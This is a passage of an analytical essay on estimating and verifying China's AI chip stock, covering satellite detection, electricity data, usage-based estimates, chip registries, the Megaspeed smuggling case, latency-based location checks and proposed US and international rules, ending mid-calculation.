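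They call satellite detection reliable above 10 megawatts, but don't report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If a classifier finds all n sites in a random sample, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 10 sites, the classifier could still miss up to 26% of all large data centers. That limit would be 10% with 30 sites and 3% with 100.

Four small sites are also too few to show that the classifier always fails below 10 megawatts, because it could miss all four even if it normally found about half of such sites. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or the resources of an intelligence agency, might reveal smaller sites.

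A test like this can also use only data centers with known locations. Those are probably easier to recognize than the ones still missing from every database, so the classifier would likely do worse in a real search. Its results are decent evidence that large, openly built sites are visible, but they can't support a claim that a country has no others.

### How many ordinary buildings a search would flag

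Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, but in a national search that rate would matter as much as the number of sites the classifier missed. Suppose a country has 6 million commercial buildings, roughly as many as the United States, and 300 AI data centers above 10 megawatts. If the classifier found all 300 but also flagged a small fraction of the other buildings, the false alarms could outnumber the data centers.

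| False-alarm rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 1 in 201 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.01% | 600 | 1 in 3 |

A classifier that is right about 99% of ordinary buildings would therefore be wrong about almost every building it flagged. Analysts could check each flagged building with a sharper image. At an assumed $500 per image and 15 minutes per building, 60,000 false alarms would cost $30 million and take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. A government could afford this, but few research groups could.

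A sharper image often would not show whether a building contains a smaller data center. If 3% of the 6 million buildings have chillers, 180,000 of them could be mistaken for a site with 1,000 H100e, and somebody would have to visit each one or find other evidence. Fifty teams making four visits a day would need 900 working days to visit them all. For sites with 100 H100e, the number of candidates rises to 2.6 million.

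False alarms are easier to reduce because they tend to come from a few kinds of structure. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a search for large poultry farms in which the first model kept flagging solar farms, as well as isolated big-box stores and stretches of freeway. The model's training images dated from 2014 to 2016, when there were far fewer solar farms. The researcher marked these errors as negative examples and retrained the model. The whole job took about a week.

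A classifier trained on American data centers would probably make new errors in China, where operators often put substations indoors and factories may look different. Retraining it on Chinese buildings would help, but someone would first need to confirm what many of those buildings are.

A second source of evidence can shorten the list if its errors are independent of the first source's errors. If a second test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, 60,000 false alarms become 600. Electricity records could provide such a test if a utility shared them, but the real reduction would be smaller because some ordinary buildings have both heavy cooling and steady power use. The search would also mostly find data centers of all kinds, so the analyst would still have to work out which held AI chips.

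### Tracking chips or finding buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should focus on tracking AI chips and their supply chain rather than "hoping to detect secret data centers". Their strongest reason is that few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor production at a few factories, whereas a data center can be almost anywhere. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites, which would make the size of any single building less important. They still recommend monitoring both the chip supply chain and data centers.

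The main difficulty is the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking could cover new chips, but point out that older ones would still have to be declared or found. Suppose a country has 2 million H100e when tracking begins and adds 1 million tracked H100e each year. After three years, 40% of its compute would still be in untracked chips, ignoring chip failures. If governments ordered an emergency halt before setting up a tracking system, all the chips would be untracked.

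Tracking chips also requires cooperation from the country that makes them. Inspectors would need access to Huawei's suppliers to follow its Ascend chips, whereas anyone can buy a satellite image of Inner Mongolia. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, which is right if governments have already agreed to cooperate, as they assume. But chip tracking offers little help to an outsider estimating the compute of a state that refuses.

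Satellite images would be more useful for checking a state's declarations than for finding everything it left out. Heim and Pilz doubted the images' value for tracking compute, but the Federation of American Scientists argues that they can independently verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. That argument is good for sites already found, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding the rest.

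*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to its main methods. To find undeclared sites, it proposes relying more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, but it is uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources become less useful at about the same sizes as satellite images do.

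All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone were, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They suggest the number of chips without a known owner as a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a company, and they guess that further work would leave about a million untraced. But a company known to own chips could keep some at a secret site, so the limit holds only if every known owner reports all its locations.

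## Working backwards from electricity and AI use

Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a country is running from the electricity its data centers use, or from how much AI its people and companies use. Neither method needs a list of sites, because chips at undiscovered sites still draw electricity and run AI that someone uses. However, both methods rely on conversion rates that nobody knows well.

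### What Chinese data centers consume

The broadest official figure is from the National Energy Administration, which said in May 2026 that China's computing centers used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. That was 1.6% of the country's electricity. Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports that the administration expects 800 TWh in 2030. It is unclear from the press accounts whether grid companies metered the centers or the centers reported their own use.

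The administration also publishes electricity use by industry. Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) gives 49.4 TWh for "internet data services" in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier. The total is probably metered, since grid companies generally bill customers by category. These numbers imply 34.3 TWh for the first half of 2025 and, if use rose steadily, between 69 and 84 TWh for the full year. That is less than half of the 170 TWh for computing centers. The gap is most likely due to classification, because a data center that a bank or telecom operator runs for itself may count under its owner's industry.

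The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* projects that Chinese data centers will use 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 170%, which puts the 2024 figure at about 103 TWh. The main input to the agency's model is the industry's projections of server shipments. An analyst who converts the modeled electricity use back into chips would therefore partly recover those projections, so the result is a poor check on a count of chip sales.

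Other estimates for 2025 fall on both sides of the official one. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts data centers at 1.2% of national demand, or about 125 TWh. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports an industry forecast of 774 TWh for 2030, which implies roughly 200 TWh in 2025. Older figures disagree even more. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) cites a state newspaper's figure of 200 TWh for 2020 and a government figure of 77 TWh for 2022. These two figures must differ in definition or method, because electricity use did not fall by more than half during two years of rapid data center construction.

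Better statistics are possible. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes metered data center electricity consumption for each quarter. The total for 2025 was 7.66 TWh, or 23% of all metered electricity in the country.

China's regional figures are patchier. People's Daily's *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (2026) reports that electricity use at the Inner Mongolia computing hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, twice the rate of the hub around Beijing. It doesn't give consumption for either hub, so nobody can convert the growth rates into chip counts. Huanqiu's *算力用电创新高* (2026) reports that electricity use at Guangdong province's 307 data centers grew 18.48% in the first four months of 2026, also without giving the amount. It does give an amount for the city of Shenzhen, 273 million kilowatt-hours between May 1 and May 27, up 20% from a year earlier. These figures almost certainly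 come from meters, because they are exact and were available quickly.

Shenzhen's data centers therefore drew about 420 megawatts on average and used around 46 million kilowatt-hours more over the 27 days than a year earlier. Most of that increase could come from LineShine, a scientific supercomputer in the same city, rather than from AI, if the city counts LineShine as a data center and it was not yet running in May 2025. At full power with a PUE of 1.3, LineShine would use about 36 million kilowatt-hours in 27 days.

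### From one terawatt-hour to a number of chips

A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that uses 1 TWh a year draws 114 megawatts on average. With a PUE of 1.4 and the power needs of Huawei's chips at Horinger, the calculation is:

- 1 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 megawatts
- 114 megawatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 82 megawatts of IT power
- 82 megawatts ÷ 2.1 kilowatts per H100e ≈ 39,000 H100e

PUE causes little of the error. Yuan gives a Chinese average of 1.48 and an official target of 1.25 for large data centers by 2025. Using those values would change the IT power only to 77 or 91 megawatts, respectively.

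The type of chip matters much more.

| Chips | IT power per H100e | H100e per TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, planned for Horinger | 3.6 kilowatts | 22,000 |
| Mostly Ascend 910C, at Horinger now | 2.1 kilowatts | 39,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 kilowatt | 82,000 |
| Nvidia B200, at Microsoft's Fairwater | 0.83 kilowatts | 99,000 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's projection that one more building at Horinger will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten took the rounded H100 figure from Nvidia's data sheet for an eight-chip server. The same electricity supports more than four times as much compute in the last row as in the first. An analyst who assumed B200s at a site full of Ascend 910Cs would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

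All four rows also assume that the chips draw their full power all year. A site's cooling system shows the most it can draw, but its metered consumption is lower whenever servers are idle. The lower the average load, the more chips a given amount of electricity implies. If the average load is 60% of the maximum, 1 TWh a year at Horinger's rate corresponds to 65,000 H100e instead of 39,000. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, describes persistently low use of the country's computing capacity, despite temporary shortages, but gives no load factor. The ministry's 71.4% utilization rate can't serve as one because it counts occupied racks.

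Annual electricity use also reflects the average stock of chips during the year, so chips installed in December hardly affect the total. If the stock doubles at a steady pace between January and December, the year-end stock is a third larger than the average.

### AI's share of the load

Most of the world's data center electricity still goes to ordinary computing. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, splits the growth: consumption by data centers optimized for AI triples, and consumption by conventional ones rises 40%. These figures are enough to work out AI's share in 2025. If A is the AI-optimized part in TWh, then:

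3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

The solution is 169 TWh, or 35% of the total. "Triples" is a round number, and a multiple of 2.8 would give 40%, while 3.2 would give 31%.

China's share is probably lower. The country accounted for about a quarter of data center electricity in 2024, according to IEA figures that Yuan cites, but Epoch AI estimates from trade and production data that it accounts for only about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022. Ten percent of 169 TWh is 17 TWh. If Chinese chips need about twice as much power for the same compute, the figure becomes 34 TWh, or 20% of the official 170 TWh. This is a rough guess, and it already relies on an estimate of China's chips.

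The full conversion is:

H100e = average power × AI share ÷ (PUE × power per H100e × average load)

The 170 TWh equals 19.4 gigawatts on average. With a PUE of 1.4, different assumptions give very different national totals.

| AI share | Power per H100e | Average load | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 kilowatts | 100% | 6.6 million |
| 35% | 2.1 kilowatts | 100% | 2.3 million |
| 35% | 2.1 kilowatts | 60% | 3.9 million |
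| 20% | 2.1 kilowatts | 60% | 2.2 million |
| 35% | 0.83 kilowatts | 60% | 9.8 million |

Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e is a reasonable average for China. Nvidia's H20s need more power per H100e, and smuggled H100s and B200s need less. The last row is unlikely, since it would require every chip in the fleet to be a smuggled B200. The fourth row is close to the supply-side count of 1.8 million H100e inside China, but it doesn't confirm that count, because the 20% share depends on an estimate of the same chips.

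Electricity use works better as a check on a total reached by another method. Running 1.8 million H100e at full power all year would take about 46 TWh, or 27% of the official figure for all of China's computing centers in 2025, so the grid could easily have supplied them. If the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS were 32-bit performance, China would have the equivalent of 28 million H100s. Those would need more than 340 TWh a year, twice the official figure, which is good independent evidence against the 32-bit reading.

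The same calculation can help check whether the jump in the ministry's AI total in late 2025 reflected real growth. Internet data services used 15.1 TWh more in the first half of 2026 than a year before, or about 3.5 gigawatts on average. At Horinger's rate, that could power 1.2 million additional H100e at full load. The ministry's total averaged roughly 1,100 EFLOPS more over the same period, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Real growth on that scale was possible, but AI chips running at full load would have needed nearly all of the extra electricity. If ordinary services also grew, many of the chips added to the total were idle, were in data centers counted under other industries, or were older chips that the ministry had only just started to count.

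Even an upper bound based on electricity use omits chips in storage, because they use no electricity. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, for example, would not appear in any power statistic, although they could run as soon as someone installed them.

### Why meters rarely reveal a hidden site

National electricity figures don't show where the power is used. To find a data center, an analyst would need individual customers' records and would search them for a large load that stays nearly constant day and night. Offices and shops don't use power this way, but many customers besides data centers do.

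Koopmanschap and Barten compared AI sites of different sizes with other facilities an investigator could confuse them with. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts, which a utility can easily see. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also draw that much around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of about 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses many in China. At 1 megawatt, the possible matches also include cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with many refrigerators. A site with 100 H100e draws about as much as a mid-size business, and the United States has millions of those.

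More frequent power measurements might distinguish AI from other steady loads. The IEA reports that the power draw of servers in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, which would not happen in a refrigerated warehouse. Ordinary billing records average power use over periods far too long to show these swings. Batteries can also smooth the swings before they reach the grid, and the IEA expects data centers to install 20–25 gigawatts of storage by 2030 for reasons unrelated to concealment.

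An operator who wants to hide can generate power on site. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Chinese computing companies generally rely on the public grid, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). That could change because a new policy, according to Huanqiu, lets wind and solar farms supply users through dedicated lines and gives priority to computing facilities.

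The larger obstacle for outsiders is getting access to electricity records. According to the IEA, open-data policies cover only about 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and foreign analysts can't expect to get customer records from a Chinese utility. Grid connection data is sometimes public, but it is a poor substitute because data centers often request more capacity than they initially need and increase their use slowly.

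Grid companies know a good deal about the data centers they supply. Yicai Global reports that data centers account for more than 10% of electricity use in the area served by State Grid Jibei, in northern Hebei. A large site there waits at least three to five years for a high-voltage connection, so the company learns of it long before any chips arrive. In August 2026, 11 computing centers in the area freed more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes to help the grid through an evening peak. In an emergency halt, the grid's meters could show within minutes whether a known site had cut its power use, but not which work had stopped, because grid operators can't see what the computers are doing.

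### ChinaTalk's estimate from AI use

The day after ChinaTalk published its count of China's chips, it published a second estimate by a different writer, based on how much AI Chinese companies run. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished. The second estimate was 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the first.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users, on average | Sum over types of use | 237,000 |
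| Chips installed for that work | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | 431,000 + 128,000 | 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

For chatbots and business software, the unit of work is the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. OpenAI has disclosed that around 200 organizations each use more than a trillion of its tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At those minimums, they use about 290 trillion tokens in total:

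290 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 41,000 H100e

ChinaTalk adds guesses for other American providers, then assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. This gives 50,000 H100e, with a plausible range of 20,000 to 70,000, more than for any other type of use.

Some of the other estimates are much weaker. ChinaTalk assigns 30,000 H100e to algorithms that recommend videos and products, although much of that work runs on other kinds of chips. It assigns another 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure the writer is least confident in. Together, these two make up almost a third of the 237,000.

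ChinaTalk's estimate for casual users doesn't match the stated conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e. It allots 1,000 H100e to 300 million users at about 1,000 tokens a day each, but at the stated rate they would need about 15,600. Casual users may get smaller models that need far less compute per token, but a 16-fold reduction is a large assumption to leave unstated. Using the stated rate would raise the final total by about 130,000 H100e.

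Token rates also go out of date quickly. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. A rate measured on last year's chatbots could therefore be much too high or much too low for this year's agents.

For training, ChinaTalk starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. It multiplies this by 1.5 because it thinks Chinese laboratories have reason to understate how much compute they use. It then estimates how many runs, failed experiments and smaller models five large laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military organizations carry out in a year. The total is 298 million H100e-hours, or about 71 of the adjusted DeepSeek runs. ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters run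 for four months a year at 80% utilization, the equivalent of 2,336 hours at full use. Running them for eight months would halve the number of chips needed.

### The last division

The calculation through the fourth row of the table gives 558,000 H100e. The final step multiplies that by five, because ChinaTalk assumes only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment. It bases the 20% on conversations and on ranges others have proposed, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

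- At 10%: 558,000 ÷ 0.10 = 5.6 million H100e
- At 20%: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e
- At 30%: 558,000 ÷ 0.30 = 1.9 million H100e

As utilization rises from 10% to 30%, the total falls by 3.72 million H100e, an average of 186,000 per percentage point. ChinaTalk reports this average as the sensitivity, but an error of one point matters most if utilization is very low. Going from 10% to 11% removes about 507,000 H100e, compared with about 133,000 from 20% to 21% and 64,000 from 29% to 30%.

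There is a more serious problem, which is that the calculation corrects for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting between runs. ChinaTalk then divides by the share of chips that are working, and lists idle training hardware again among the reasons that the share is so low. If 20% really is the share of chips working at a given moment, the number to divide is the compute in use at that moment. That is 237,000 H100e for answering users plus 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year):

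271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

The corrected total is half the published one, with a range from 900,000 to 2.7 million. A total of 2.8 million would require fewer than 10% of the chips to be working at any time, just below ChinaTalk's own range. The 20% figure would make sense in the published calculation only if it meant the share of chips in active service, with the other 80% in transit, in reserve or still being set up. Companies that also smuggle chips and rent more abroad seem unlikely to have so many out of service.

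The close match between ChinaTalk's two totals is therefore weak evidence for either. The writers worked independently, but choosing freely between 10% and 30% could have produced a match with almost any supply-side count between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

### Subtracting chips in other countries

A person in Shanghai who asks a chatbot a question can't tell whether the answer came from Inner Mongolia or Malaysia. An estimate based on use therefore includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it can miss chips in China that serve foreign companies. The correction has to work in both directions:

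chips in the country = (work done for domestic companies − the part done abroad + work done at home for foreign companies) ÷ utilization

ChinaTalk's estimate already includes some foreign demand, such as requests from DeepSeek's many users outside China. Those requests run on Chinese hardware, so the chips belong in China's national total. The work Chinese companies do on chips rented abroad is harder to remove from the estimate, since neither they nor the chips' owners publish how much work those chips do.

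A shortcut is to subtract the rented chips themselves. ChinaTalk's supply-side count includes about 1 million H100e abroad, which would leave 1.8 million in China. This again equals the supply-side figure, but only because the two totals were nearly equal before the same number was subtracted from both.

The shortcut also assumes that rented chips are idle as often as owned ones, but they are probably busier, because companies have less reason to rent chips they don't use. At about 27% utilization, 1 million rented H100e would do all of the work that ChinaTalk estimates for Chinese AI, with nothing left for the chips in China. Either ChinaTalk's estimate of demand is too low, Chinese companies rent much less than 1 million H100e, or they leave most of what they rent idle. An underestimate of demand seems most likely, given how little Chinese companies disclose about business and government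 use.

ChinaTalk hoped to infer how much computing Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, which in principle equals total demand minus the capacity of the chips inside China. With 1.8 million H100e in China and a demand estimate between 1.9 and 5.6 million, the rented amount could be from 100,000 to 3.8 million. Rental contracts or the cloud providers' customer records would answer the question far better than refining the token counts.

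## Tracking individual chips to their locations

Company accounts, customs records and electricity data give totals but do not identify individual chips. Epoch AI, for example, calculates how many chips Nvidia has sold from revenue and average prices. A registry would list each chip with its serial number, owner, address and the date someone last confirmed it was there. No government is publicly known to keep one for all its AI chips, but companies, banks and officials hold some of the information it would contain.

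### Serial numbers, warranties and inspections

In November 2026, reporters traced a rack of chips in Shanghai back to its maker. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, at a Shanghai data center. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the companies had pledged a 72-chip rack as security for a $14 million bank loan. The loan filing included the rack's serial number, and Bloomberg found the manufacturer through a public warranty database.

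The manufacturer was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server company. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Gigabyte matched the number to a server it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The customer had to promise in writing not to divert it, and Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the server reached China.

Each record in this chain covers only part of what a registry would contain.

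| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker's sales records | Serial number and first buyer | Later owners and addresses |
| Warranty database | Serial number and manufacturer | Current location |
| Loan filing | Serial number and borrower | Chips that nobody has borrowed against |
| Export license | Approved buyer and destination | Sales that needed no license, and later moves |
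| End-use check | Hardware at one address on one day | Other addresses and other days |

Loan filings could be useful in China. TechSpot cites a Reuters report that companies linked to Alice Huang, a businesswoman connected to the Shanghai site, had pledged up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it registered there. If all of it were 72-chip racks at $3 million each, that would be about 6,500 chips. Repair records are less promising because Nvidia says it doesn't service or repair restricted chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

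An end-use check is a visit to confirm that hardware is where the buyer said it would be. One case in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling involved a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to ensure that the equipment was properly installed. If that account is accurate, the visit did not keep the chips out of China. Checks that rely on counting boxes can also be fooled by replica servers, which were allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

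National schemes are at an early stage. *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025) describes an effort that followed pressure from Washington. A few months later, Malaysia began requiring export permits for American AI chips. These permits record legal exports but not the locations of chips that stay in the country.

### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

The most detailed public attempt to match a company's purchases with its hardware concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, which used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 GPUs. In its own inspections, Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000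 GPUs.

- Gap: 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports
- Average import value: $4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 ≈ $33,800 per chip
- Value of the gap: 50,000 × $33,800 ≈ $1.7 billion
- Compute, if 80% are B200s and the rest H100s: 40,000 × 2.53 + 10,000 ≈ 111,000 H100e

The gap between the import records and Nvidia's catalog doesn't prove that 50,000 chips went to China, and Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data. Megaspeed may also have legally sold some of the hardware, or imported some for other owners, which a catalog of "Megaspeed-owned" equipment would leave out.

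Installation delays are a weaker explanation. Bloomberg found that one batch of Blackwells had arrived only the month before, but most had come more than six months earlier, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news. MEXC also reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the data centers. More than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models, and the catalog of 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. The teams' observation must therefore cover fewer places or an earlier date than the catalog.

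Megaspeed denied all the allegations and said it complied with US export controls. Nvidia said it had inspected the data centers several times, accounted for all the chips on site, and found no evidence of diversion. If Nvidia is right, either the import count was too high or Nvidia found another 50,000 chips that the catalog left out. Nvidia has not published a list of serial numbers that would show which explanation is correct.

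Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed months before it gave this assurance. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check. The departments did not disclose how many chips the agents found. The case is now a criminal investigation.

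*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another Bloomberg finding, that the imports continued after the ban. At the earlier average price, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips. They may have come from server makers or from orders placed before the ban. A chip designer's sales list can't show where its chips are if other companies keep reselling them.

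Malaysia is now investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported its imports to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List. This restricts new sales but doesn't locate chips already sold. The Shanghai rack doesn't account for the unlocated chips either, because it holds only 72 and Gigabyte declined to comment on whether Megaspeed was a customer.

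*Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that the law firm will take a new inventory of all of Megaspeed's GPUs, and that the company says it cooperated with American inspections. The hardware may have moved since the first count, because Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed lost 68.4 megawatts of capacity at a Malaysian site. If that was all IT power, it could have run about 33,000 B200s.

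With a registry, inspectors could test the company's claim without counting everything. They would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 37% were missing, the chance of finding all of the first ten would be:

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

If only 1% of a company's chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The company would have to show them the selected chips quickly, before it could bring missing ones in from elsewhere or relabel others.

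### Verifying a location by timing a reply

Inspections are slow, so some proposals would have chips confirm their locations remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that measures how long a chip takes to respond to servers around the world. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The maker stores a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip and puts the matching public key in the registry.
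2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message and starts a clock. Because the message is random, the owner can't prepare the reply in advance.
3. The chip signs the message with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm which chip signed the message.
5. The delay gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

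The last step is a short calculation:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply 3 milliseconds after sending it a request. The chip is then at most 200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometers from the server, so it can't be in China. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

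An owner could in theory use a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, faster than fiber. A cautious verifier would therefore set the distance limit at 450 kilometers, which still rules out China. The time the chip needs to sign the message only makes it look farther away than it is.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the reply may have taken a long detour or been delayed by network traffic. A delay of 25 milliseconds would be consistent with a chip in Hainan, but also with one in Johor whose reply was held up in this way. The test can only confirm that a chip is near a server, so verifiers would need servers close to the declared sites, and even closer near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out a chip across the border only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds.

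The method depends on keeping the private key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A smuggler could load the key onto a cheap computer in Johor, which would respond promptly while the chip ran in Shanghai. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering, and they are most concerned about well-resourced governments, which are much harder to stop than ordinary smugglers.

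They also suggest adding a second processor to existing chips to handle the replies. That would avoid waiting for new chips, but the owner must not be able to detach the processor and leave it behind.

Verifiers would also have to decide what to do about chips that don't respond. If 5% of chips fail each year, a company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 unresponsive chips after a year from failures alone. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips, because otherwise owners could report smuggled ones as failures.

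### The Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department's new rule

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

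The bill's checks on chip location could be much weaker than the timing method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location signals. Commerce would choose among them, and a company's own statement would add little to the written promise Gigabyte already had. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, so owners who knew the schedule could move chips beforehand. This is a good criticism, and surprise visits would be a simple remedy.

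The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account. If Foster is right, the technical objection looks weak, though a working system might still fail against a determined attack.

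Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. It was one of three chip security bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed measures restricting chip sales to China. If the bill is among them, the endorsement probably improves its chances.

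Since November 19, the Commerce Department has required exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but exporters must report those sales. The department will therefore have much better records of new shipments to the region where Megaspeed operated.

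The rule also requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s across one data center or several linked ones. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. Their applications could reveal some of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are among the hardest to estimate.

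### The registry in a draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a far more ambitious plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms on them could take over part of the work.

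Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. That is two ordinary eight-chip servers, worth about $500,000 in 2025, or six B200s. The limit is nearly 50 times lower than the Commerce Department's threshold and about 600 times smaller than the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect.

The agreement's limits on training help explain why the number is so low. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

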